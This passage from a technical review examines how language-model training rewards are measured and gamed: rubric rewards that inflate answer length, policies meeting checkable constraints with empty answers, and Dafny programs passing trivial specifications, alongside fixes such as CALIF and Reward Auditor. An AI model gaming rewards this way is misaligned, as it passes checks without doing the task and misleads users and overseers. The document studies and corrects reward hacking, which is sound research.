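$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\right].$$

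If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. A gap of zero would mean the rubric no longer makes a difference.

The answers written with the rubric are a good target. In medicine, the untrained policy's reference reward was 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. The reward with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak verifier, so the gap didn't narrow as a result of the target getting worse. Length doesn't explain the results either, because answers grew longer with the weak verifiers than with the others, yet the gap stopped closing in those runs.

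In each of the four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, while the weak verifiers' rewards did not indicate that training should stop. The gap also had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference reward within each run, but this is weaker evidence, because two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly whatever causes them.

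Stopping at the right time made little difference in the medical runs with the weak verifier and policies of three sizes. According to the paper, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13% of the reference reward, while choosing the one with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because its ideal is a set of answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but judges who didn't see the rubric thought the answers had become worse.

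### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from that run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (A breakdown of these results that leaves out ties gives 86% and 82%.) Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

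| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges gave higher ratings for completeness and lower ones for correctness, concision, relevance and overall quality. The overall rating fell less when the training verifier was strong (0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science) than when it was weak (2.26 and 1.65).

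The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of decided cases. Answers to these prompts also grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly three. The difference in preferences must come from the prompts, because these judges didn't see HealthBench's rubrics and training didn't use them. Mahmoud and colleagues instead link the weaker effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics.

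The judges were also told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The correctness scale counts errors, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more. A policy that writes three times as many claims with the same accuracy will therefore get a lower rating. More errors are still bad for a patient, but the fall of 0.85 doesn't show that individual claims became less reliable.

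Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, show how much the instructions can affect such preferences. They trained the same policy on the same data with several rewards, then judged some of the trained models using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and a different set. One trained model beat the untrained one on 20.7% of medical prompts under the first instructions and on 88.6% under the second. They don't report results under the second instructions for ordinary rubric training.

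The result also depends on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The evidence for a decline in quality is therefore fairly strong in medicine and weak elsewhere.

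### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. About 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depends on the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any answer.

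Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across checkpoints on the same prompt, length had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of presence criteria met and almost zero with the share of absence criteria met. Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents differences in difficulty from distorting the result, but anything that rises steadily during training will still correlate with length. Length had a correlation of 0.20 with the number of false claims and −0.01 with the proportion of false claims, which supports the idea that longer answers contain more errors because they contain more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes a cause and suggest experiments such as giving absence criteria more weight.

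Ryu and colleagues ran that experiment, and it hardly helped. They had more success with a reward that takes into account what else is in the answer. A language model splits the answer into sentences and judges whether each is factually correct. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so repetition earns little. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit is high enough. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and coverage $C$ is the usual rubric score. The reward combines them as

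$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives coverage more influence.

Suppose six of an answer's ten sentences are necessary and correct, and its coverage is 0.40. With $\beta = 1$, the combined reward is 0.48. Now suppose the policy adds ten more sentences, only one of which is necessary and correct, and coverage rises to 0.45. The ordinary rubric reward increases, but precision falls to 0.35, so the combined reward drops to 0.39.

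| Reward in medical training | Coverage | Preferred to the untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| General criteria for necessity and correctness added | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage and precision, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

In science, with $\beta = 1.25$, adding precision raised the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model from 38.6% to 61.5%. These results are much stronger causal evidence than the correlations, because the prompts, criteria and untrained policy stayed the same. They also suggest that the small weight on absence criteria isn't the main problem. A criterion against one error doesn't penalize the many other ways to pad an answer. But the new reward scores correctness and necessity, which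 are close to what the final judge assesses, so some increase in how often it preferred the trained model was likely.

### Missing criteria or a bad way of adding them up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation, which is that a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for missing a crucial one. In the chest pain example, an answer can earn half the reward without mentioning an ambulance. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more item from the rubric, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

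The team then trained Qwen3-4B with different ways of combining the criteria. "Appropriateness" is the score DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave on physicians' criteria that weren't part of the training. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
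| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with added conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, and using a single overall score recovered nearly 40%. Mahmoud and colleagues' second comparison can't show whether a disagreement comes from the criteria or from the way the reward adds them up, because judges without the rubric use neither. Most of the loss remains under every alternative, so missing criteria could also explain much of it.

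The run in the third row also tests whether length itself caused the loss. Its answers were 42% shorter than those after training with the weighted sum, but appropriateness rose by only 1.1 points. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss. The experiment doesn't rule out some effect, though, because weighted-sum training had made answers about four times as long, and the shorter ones were still more than twice their original length.

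### Measuring both errors against exact rules

Instruction following allows a similar split without a panel of models, because programs can check constraints such as a word limit. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with different combinations of verifiers and checklists, which are rubrics with equal weights. They tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. The model scored 73.9 before this training, and the table gives scores after 200 steps.

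| Source of the checklist | Verifier: GPT-OSS-20B | Verifier: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The exact constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Training with exact constraints and a program as the verifier gave a score of 87.2. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and checklists from DeepSeek-R1, replacing the checklists with the exact constraints added 2.6 points, and also replacing the verifier with the program added another 0.6. With GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding gains were 3.5 and 1.3 points. Gaps in the checklist therefore seem to lower the score more than verifier errors do once the verifier is reasonably good, although differences of one or two points could be due to chance with so few prompts. Verifier errors matter more when the verifier is poor. Training brought no improvement when the untrained policy applied DeepSeek-R1's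 checklists.

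## Logic and instruction-following training: gains in form and gains in substance

IFEval's programs can check exactly whether an answer stays under a word limit, but not whether it contains anything useful. A policy that scores higher after training may have improved in form, in substance, or in one while getting worse in the other. Measuring form and substance separately on the policy's outputs can show which of these happened. Logic problems are a good first test because a program can check some of the substance too.

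### Right answers and sound steps

*Rubric as Reward*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, splits the reward for a logic problem into five criteria. The policy reads some premises and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. A program can check whether the answer is right, whether the output has the required format, and whether each reasoning step is valid (using Z3, a logic solver). The other two criteria, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, require judgement.

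Suppose the premises are that every bird in a garden is a finch, every finch can sing, and Pip is a bird in the garden. The conclusion is that Pip can sing. If the policy writes "Pip is a bird in the garden, so Pip is a bird" and then answers "true" in the right format, it meets all three machine-checkable criteria. But its reasoning leaves out two premises and doesn't show that Pip can sing.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five reward conditions and tested it on 166 hard problems from FOLIO and ProntoQA. Rewarding the machine-checkable criteria separately gave the best accuracy, 51.8%, 6.6 points above the baseline. It also beat a reward that merged the same checks into one composite. GRPO normally uses one reward number per output, so separating the criteria probably helped by changing their weights or giving partial credit.

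Conditions with almost the same accuracy scored quite differently on the five criteria. Training tended to raise scores on the machine-checkable criteria and lower them on the other two, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". A policy that learned to write safe, trivial steps like the one about Pip would show this pattern.

The accuracy figures are less certain than the ranking suggests. With 166 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is

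$$\sqrt{\frac{0.518 \times 0.482}{166}} \approx 0.039,$$

or 3.9 points. For the difference between two independent results it is about 5.5 points, so a gain of 6.6 could easily be chance. However, every condition faced the same problems, and the comparison can be more precise than that. The gain of 6.6 points is a net change of 11 problems. If training fixed 13 problems and broke 2, the improvement is hard to dismiss. If it fixed 40 and broke 29, the same net gain is weak evidence. A developer therefore needs the gross change, the number of results that changed in each direction, as well as the net change.

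*Logic-Verified GRPO* used the same base model and problem collections to compare two rewards, one for the final answer alone and one that also gives credit for each step that Z3 accepts. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. On problems where the right answer is "unknown", accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.6% with step rewards but fell to 38.9% with answer-only rewards. The paper concludes that checking steps helps a policy recognise when no proof exists. These percentages match 15, 20 and 14 right answers out of 36, so if there were only 36 such problems, the gain was five problems and the fall was one.

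Reasoning can also remain unsound after a much larger gain in answer accuracy. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the reward was 1 for a correctly formatted right answer, 0.1 for a correctly formatted wrong one, and 0 for bad formatting. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on hard problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, but its written reasoning still often contained invalid steps. Formatting can't explain a gain this large, so the policy did get better at finding answers, but not at writing sound arguments for them.

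Even a reward with several logical checks can leave part of the reasoning unchecked. *VeriLogic* (2026) has the policy work through a separate path for each possible answer. It scores the final answer, the format, each path's verdict and any formal proof submitted for it, and whether the reasoning, proof and final decision agree. These checks don't verify every sentence the policy writes between the verdicts and proofs.

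### A net gain of 15 and a gross change of 81

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciIF*, give enough figures to separate gross from net change. They trained Qwen3-8B to follow scientific conventions, such as stating units and assumptions, and then tested it on IFEval to see whether the training had made it better at following instructions in general. It passed 435 of the 541 items before training and 450 after. They report that 48 items were newly passed, so 33 must have been newly failed:

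| | Passed after training | Failed after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 402 | 33 | 435 |
| Failed before | 48 | 58 | 106 |
| Total | 450 | 91 | 541 |

The net gain is 2.8 points, but the result changed on 81 items (15%). If each change were equally likely to go either way, a net change of at least 15 items would occur about one time in ten. The evidence for a general improvement is therefore weak.

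The model improved most on instructions about sentence and word limits, upper or lower case, forbidden keywords, letter counts and banned punctuation. In one example, the instruction is to write an advertisement entirely in JSON. The untrained model adds an introduction and wraps the JSON in a code block, while the trained one outputs only the JSON. Su and colleagues conclude that training made the model less chatty and better at controlling length.

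That may be true, but they describe only the 48 gains. The 33 losses could include many of the same types of instruction, in which case the training would have moved errors from some answers to others more than it removed them. Breaking down both groups by instruction type would settle this, but it wouldn't show whether the answers became better or worse in substance, because IFEval scores only the constraints.

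### Meeting the constraint with an empty answer

Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured both form and substance in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). They used IFBench, which takes ordinary requests and adds constraints that a program can check. They recorded whether each response met the constraints and had language models rate, from 1 to 10, how well it answered the request.

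DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but scored 2.00. Among the leading models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers, although all of them answered well without constraints.

They found the same pattern in three pairs of public OLMo 3 checkpoints. In each pair, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning met more constraints than the one before it but had lower answer quality. This is consistent with reward hacking, but OLMo 3's training covered other tasks too, so the comparison can't show that the reward for meeting constraints caused the decline.

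Their own training runs isolate the cause much better. They trained five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with a reward equal to the share of constraints met. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. In one example, the model must define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullets. The untrained model defines them in ordinary sentences, so it fails the constraint. The trained model meets the constraint by listing the four words with the markers, but it doesn't define any of them.

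Quality fell by 2.05 points where only the trained policy met the constraints, but it also fell by 1.26 points where both policies met them. In one case where both passed, the untrained model explained a piece of code without using any word more than five times, while the trained model's entire explanation was "config". A count of newly passed and newly failed items would leave out the cases where both passed.

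### CALIF: a reward for staying close to a normal answer

Yoon and colleagues derive their correction from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response, then

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor says how likely the response is to satisfy the constraints, and the usual reward covers it. The second says how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone, and the usual reward leaves it out. CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) adds a bonus based on the second factor:

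1. Before training, the policy writes one response with the constraints and one without them.
2. A frozen copy of the policy calculates the average log-probability per token of each response, given only the request. These two values, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, are normally the lower and upper bounds.
3. During training, the frozen copy scores each new response in the same way, which gives $\ell$.
4. If $\ell$ is between the bounds and the response meets at least one constraint, it earns a bonus of 0.1. If $\ell$ is below $\ell_0$, the response keeps its ordinary reward. If $\ell$ is above $\ell_1$, it gets zero.

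Suppose the bounds for the music request are −1.5 and −0.9, and the policy writes four responses:

| Response | $\ell$ | Ordinary reward | CALIF reward | CALIF advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four words with markers | −5.0 | 1 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Definitions in the required list | −1.2 | 1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Definitions in ordinary sentences | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| The required list with one phrase repeated many times | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |

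The empty list still gets a positive advantage here, because the bonus is small compared with the reward for meeting the constraint. But if every response in the group meets the constraint, only the bonus differs. With two empty lists and two proper ones, GRPO's normalisation turns a 0.1 difference into advantages of −1 for the empty lists and +1 for the proper ones. This may be why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus size tested, from 0.001 to 1.

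These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, without its reasoning mode:

| Training reward | Constraints met | Quality (1 to 10) | Average $\ell$ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
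| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Constraints plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The last row shows why the upper bound is necessary. Without it, a higher likelihood always increased the reward, and the policy wrote long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original policy also worked less well than CALIF. The penalty that fully preserved quality raised constraint satisfaction only to 23.00%.

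Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, less than half the gain from the ordinary reward, and left quality nearly unchanged at 4.59. Some of the missing gain was probably in form only, but some may have been real improvement, lost because CALIF also holds the policy close to its old way of answering. Users want responses that both meet the constraints and answer the request well, and these averages don't give the share that do.

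Likelihood doesn't measure truth either, since a familiar falsehood can be very likely. The upper bound also assumes that the original policy already answers the request well. So CALIF is better understood as a way to preserve substance than as a way to teach it.

### Proven programs that don't solve the task

A formal proof seems to measure substance much better than likelihood does, but its value depends on the statement it proves. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed verification and 0.1 if it only compiled without errors. Any other program earned 0, as did any that changed the specification or switched off the verifier.

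The average reward on 265 validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. A verified program earned 1, a program that only built earned 0.1, and any other program earned 0. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of programs must therefore have been verified, so partial credit for building explains little of the rise. The initial 0.022 could have come entirely from programs that built but were not verified.

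Most of the gain was therefore in verified programs, but Tan warns that this isn't necessarily progress on the original tasks. In one task, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the remaining area of a farm, and the policy just called it. Splitting the reward into building and verification wouldn't reveal either problem, because both faults were in the specifications, much like the rubric gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

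The examples come from only five validation prompts that Tan logged throughout training, so they don't show how much of the 0.581 reward came from hacking. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications were reasonably faithful, weren't trivial, and revealed little of the solution. In a new run on these tasks, the validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The new tasks were harder and required a different output format, so the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure the earlier hacking. A later version that let the policy revise its program using the verifier's error messages raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

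### When a model's opinion measures the substance

Comparing form with substance can detect a policy that gains in one while losing in the other, if the loss is large enough to show up in the measure of substance. Yoon and colleagues measured substance mostly through the judgments of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was instructed to consider depth and creativity as well as accuracy, so a response can score lower simply for obeying a tight constraint. For example, an explanation without repeated words will be less thorough, and the person who requested it has to accept that.

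This doesn't explain the main result. The models trained with the ordinary reward and with CALIF faced the same constraints. On prompts where the untrained policy had failed and the trained one passed, quality fell by 2.05 points with the ordinary reward and only 0.28 with CALIF, though the two groups don't contain exactly the same prompts. A simple preference for long answers doesn't explain the result either, since the repetitive responses of 1,677 tokens got the lowest rating in the table. ComplexBench, which scores criteria separately, also supports the result. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on constraints alone raised its score for format from 51.43 to 55.35 but lowered its score for usefulness and factuality from 58.89 to 49.99.

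Smaller differences are harder to trust, especially when a model's ratings are part of the reward. Yoon and colleagues also trained Tülu 3 with a bonus for responses that Qwen3-30B-A3B rated highly, using the same rating instructions as the final test. This policy got a higher quality rating than the one trained with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but its ComplexBench score for usefulness and factuality was 55.73, below both CALIF's 58.60 and the untrained model's 58.89. The policy may have learned to get high ratings from this kind of judge without becoming more useful.

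Similar scores from two judges can also hide errors. In Su and colleagues' work, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash gave compliance scores of 68.7% and 88.0% under the original instructions. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the scores were 79.1% and 81.4%. The 2.3-point gap is again a net figure, so the judges could disagree on anywhere from 2.3% to 39.5% of verdicts.

Attaching constraints to questions with known answers can reduce the dependence on opinion. SciIF does this in its own 334 science problems, and its verifier checks correctness with exact rules where it can. Training raised the share of responses that met all their constraints from 2.1% to 7.0%. In the main results, correct answers rose from 24.3% to 31.7%, but an appendix gives 25.7% after reinforcement learning. The gain in substance could therefore be about 25 more problems solved, or only about five.

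## Reward Auditor and the attribution of a change to one component

A gain of five problems may be chance, and even a real gain doesn't show which part of a system produced it. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses both issues for reward models. It changes one feature of a prompt or an answer, such as its language, and tests whether the model's preference for the right answer weakens. It compares every item with an altered copy of itself, whereas subset benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 use different items for each skill.

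### Paired falls in confidence

The measure is the reward model's confidence in the right answer, meaning the Bradley-Terry probability that it beats the wrong one. Zang and colleagues call a model suitable for a kind of change if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin the developer can tolerate. Confidence can reveal a weakness that accuracy misses. Suppose someone adds a meaningless web link to five prompts:

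| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The model still prefers the right answer every time, so its accuracy stays at 100%, but every confidence has fallen. If $\bar d$ is the average fall, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the falls and $N$ the number of pairs, the test statistic and the effect size are

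$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt N}, \qquad e = \frac{\bar d}{s_d}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is 0.05 and $s_d$ is about 0.016, so $t$ is 7.1 and $e$ is 3.2. An unpaired test would not detect the fall of 0.05, because the differences between one pair and the next are much larger.

Zang and colleagues get a p-value by flipping the signs of the falls at random. If the link made no difference, each fall could just as well have been a rise. Five falls have 32 possible combinations of signs, and only one gives an average as high as the observed one, so p is 1/32, or about 0.03. With more pairs, a program samples $B$ random combinations, counts the $c$ that give a $t$ at least as large as the real one, and reports $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

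The sign-flipping test doesn't require the falls in confidence to follow a normal distribution, which they often don't. Zang and colleagues say the ordinary t-test is unreliable for this reason. For one kind of change, the t-test's p-values had a correlation of −0.02 with those of a standard rank-based test, compared with 0.97 for the sign-flipping test. That difference looks too large, because with a hundred or more pairs the sign-flipping test and the t-test usually give almost the same p-value. Perhaps their t-test was two-sided and so also counted rises in confidence as significant.

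The effect size is also high when the falls are consistent, even if they are small. In the example, it is 3.2, about twice the largest effect in the audit, yet no preference changed. In GRPO, shrinking all the score gaps in a group by the same factor would not change the advantages.

### Correcting for many tests

Zang and colleagues test each model on ten kinds of change. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $\alpha k/L$, and flags that result and all those above it in the list. With five invented p-values and $\alpha = 0.05$:

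| Rank | Change | p-value | Limit | Within limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translation | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Synonyms | 0.021 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Typing errors | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Markdown | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | Quotation marks | 0.410 | 0.05 | No | No |

The p-value for synonyms is above its own limit, but the procedure still flags synonyms because a p-value further down the list meets its limit. Without a correction, Markdown would count as a fourth weakness. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which flags a result only if its p-value is at most 0.05/5, would leave only translation.

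Zang and colleagues use a variant that accounts for groups by dividing each limit by a weight, the estimated probability that the change has no effect. If the weight is 0.5 for changes to answers, where weaknesses are common, and 1 for changes to prompts, the limit for Markdown at rank 4 rises from 0.04 to 0.08, so the procedure now flags it.

### Weaknesses in 26 reward models

The main audit covers 26 reward models on the chat part of RM-Bench, which has 129 prompts. These counts come from the published results:

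| Change | Applied to | Models with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Random username at the end | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link at the end | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Synonyms for key words | Answers | 20 |
| Longer, more detailed text | Answers | 4 |
| Markdown structure | Answers | 9 |
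| Translation | Answers | 22 |
| Translation with added structure | Answers | 11 |

Four models have no significant falls: Starling-RM-34B, tulu-2-dpo-13b and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The other 22 have a significant fall after translation. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest models on RewardBench 2, has six weaknesses, with effects of 0.549 for translation and 0.449 for synonyms. Its confidence rises when both answers become longer or gain Markdown. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 is robust to every change to the prompt but has effects of 0.774 for longer answers and 0.906 for Markdown.

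The correction seems to explain some odd results. The newer Skywork-Gemma model has three effects between 0.18 and 0.20, none marked significant, while an effect of 0.162 is significant for Llama3-8B-IDRM. Llama3-8B-IDRM has six stronger effects, which loosen the significance threshold for the seventh. The Qwen3-8B row doesn't fit this pattern, because an effect of 0.109 is marked significant even though, with 129 prompts, its p-value is about 0.11 before correction. Zang and colleagues report that 80.7% of models, or 21 of 26, have a weakness, which would be right if Qwen3-8B had none.

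The two largest counts are hard to interpret, especially the one for synonyms. RM-Bench's wrong chat answers often differ from the right ones by only a word or two, and a paraphrase can remove that difference. In one of Zang and colleagues' examples, the original answer describes flæskesteg, a Danish pork dish, as "roast beef", and the paraphrase calls it roasted pork belly. If "beef" was the planted error, the paraphrase corrected it, and a good reward model should become less confident. In their example of a longer answer, the original correctly works out that a date falls on a Tuesday, but the expanded version concludes that it is a Wednesday.

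A fall in confidence on safety prompts can reflect a shift towards refusing or complying rather than a loss of discrimination. On prompts that only sound alarming, where the right response is to help, a random username lowered FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1's confidence with an effect of 0.871. On harmful prompts, where the right response is to refuse, the same change raised its confidence by about as much (−0.892). Web links had similar effects (0.578 and −0.734). The simplest explanation is that noise in the prompt makes this model favour refusals. Quotation marks had the opposite effects on internlm2-20b-reward (−1.003 and 0.536). Testing only one kind of safety prompt would have made each model look either fragile or robust, depending on which kind was used.

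Significant falls in confidence were much rarer in code (16 out of 260) than in chat (107). Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are more robust in objective domains. But a model's confidence could not fall much if it was already unsure which program was correct. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass every test, because its confidence would be 0.5 before and after. Suitability is therefore informative only alongside accuracy or another measure of discrimination.

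### Evidence from training

To find out whether these weaknesses affect training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They used each to train two copies of a Llama 3 8B policy with PPO. The first copy was trained on clean prompts, and the second on altered prompts with instructions to write answers with the stylistic changes from the audit. A GPT model then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts. The higher a reward model's risk score, the less often the second copy won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The change in the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of only −0.261 with the same win rates.

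This is good evidence that some of the weaknesses matter in training, but the correlation is less impressive than its size suggests. The ten models came from the two ends of the risk scale. If all five low-risk models had done better than all five high-risk ones, the correlation would have averaged about −0.76 even with a random order within each group. The audit and the training also used prompts from the same part of RM-Bench. Because each policy was compared only with its twin, the test measures how much noise harmed training, not which reward model produced the best policy.

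The comparison with accuracy is even weaker because Zang and colleagues didn't choose the models for extreme changes in accuracy. Some of the accuracy figures also look doubtful. For example, extra spaces around punctuation supposedly changed SOLAR's accuracy by 57 points while barely affecting its confidence.

### Dividing a gain between reading and judgement

Reward Auditor keeps the reward model fixed and changes the input. A developer who has updated a verifier has the opposite problem, because the verifier itself has changed, often in several ways at once. Suppose the new version has a better parser and a retrained model for judging answers. If missing verdicts count as errors, overall accuracy is the share of outputs that the verifier can read, $s$, times its accuracy on those outputs, $c$:

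| | Share read, $s$ | Accuracy on those, $c$ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.6000 |
| After | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.7154 |

The gain is 0.1154. How much of it comes from reading depends on the accuracy used to value the extra outputs. At the old accuracy of 0.75, raising the share read by 18 percentage points adds 0.1350. At the new accuracy of 0.73, it adds 0.1314. Averaging the other factor over both versions gives

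$$\underbrace{(0.98-0.80)\times\frac{0.75+0.73}{2}}_{\text{reading: }+0.1332} \;+\; \underbrace{(0.73-0.75)\times\frac{0.80+0.98}{2}}_{\text{judgement: }-0.0178} \;=\; 0.1154.$$

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 to explain differences between rates. A country can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often. For each age group, Kitagawa's method weights the difference in the group's share of the population by the average of the two countries' death rates, and the difference in death rates by the average of the two shares. The verifier example has two groups, readable and unreadable outputs, and accuracy on the unreadable ones is always zero.

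Economists use a related regression-based method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) acknowledge that Kitagawa's work came first and explain that the two methods have the same aim but coincide only in special circumstances.

### When newly readable outputs are harder

The arithmetic attributes −0.0178 to judgement, but the verifier's judgement may not have become worse. The two values of $c$ come from different outputs, and in practice the ones that only the new version can read are quite likely to be harder. A parser that fails on sets and intervals leaves out the answers that are hardest to compare, and a verifier that runs out of tokens usually does so on the problems that need the most reasoning.

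Suppose there are 10,000 outputs. The old version read 8,000 of them and judged 6,000 correctly. The new version reads the same 8,000 and another 1,800, and judges 7,154 correctly in total. All of these cases fit those figures:

| Judgement on the shared outputs | Correct on the 8,000 shared outputs | Correct on the 1,800 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 6,080 (76.0%) | 1,074 (59.7%) |
| Unchanged | 6,000 (75.0%) | 1,154 (64.1%) |
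| Worse | 5,840 (73.0%) | 1,314 (73.0%) |

The method gives −0.0178 every time. The remedy is to compare the two versions on the outputs that both could parse. Xin did this when comparing the string normaliser with the SymPy cascade, using rewrites where both returned a verdict.

The sign-flipping test also works for this comparison. Each shared output counts as +1 if only the new version judges it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. As in the logic experiments, a given net gain is weaker evidence when more verdicts changed in total. The gain of 80 in the top row is very unlikely to be chance if the new version fixed 100 verdicts and broke 20, but it is weak evidence if it fixed 1,580 and broke 1,500.

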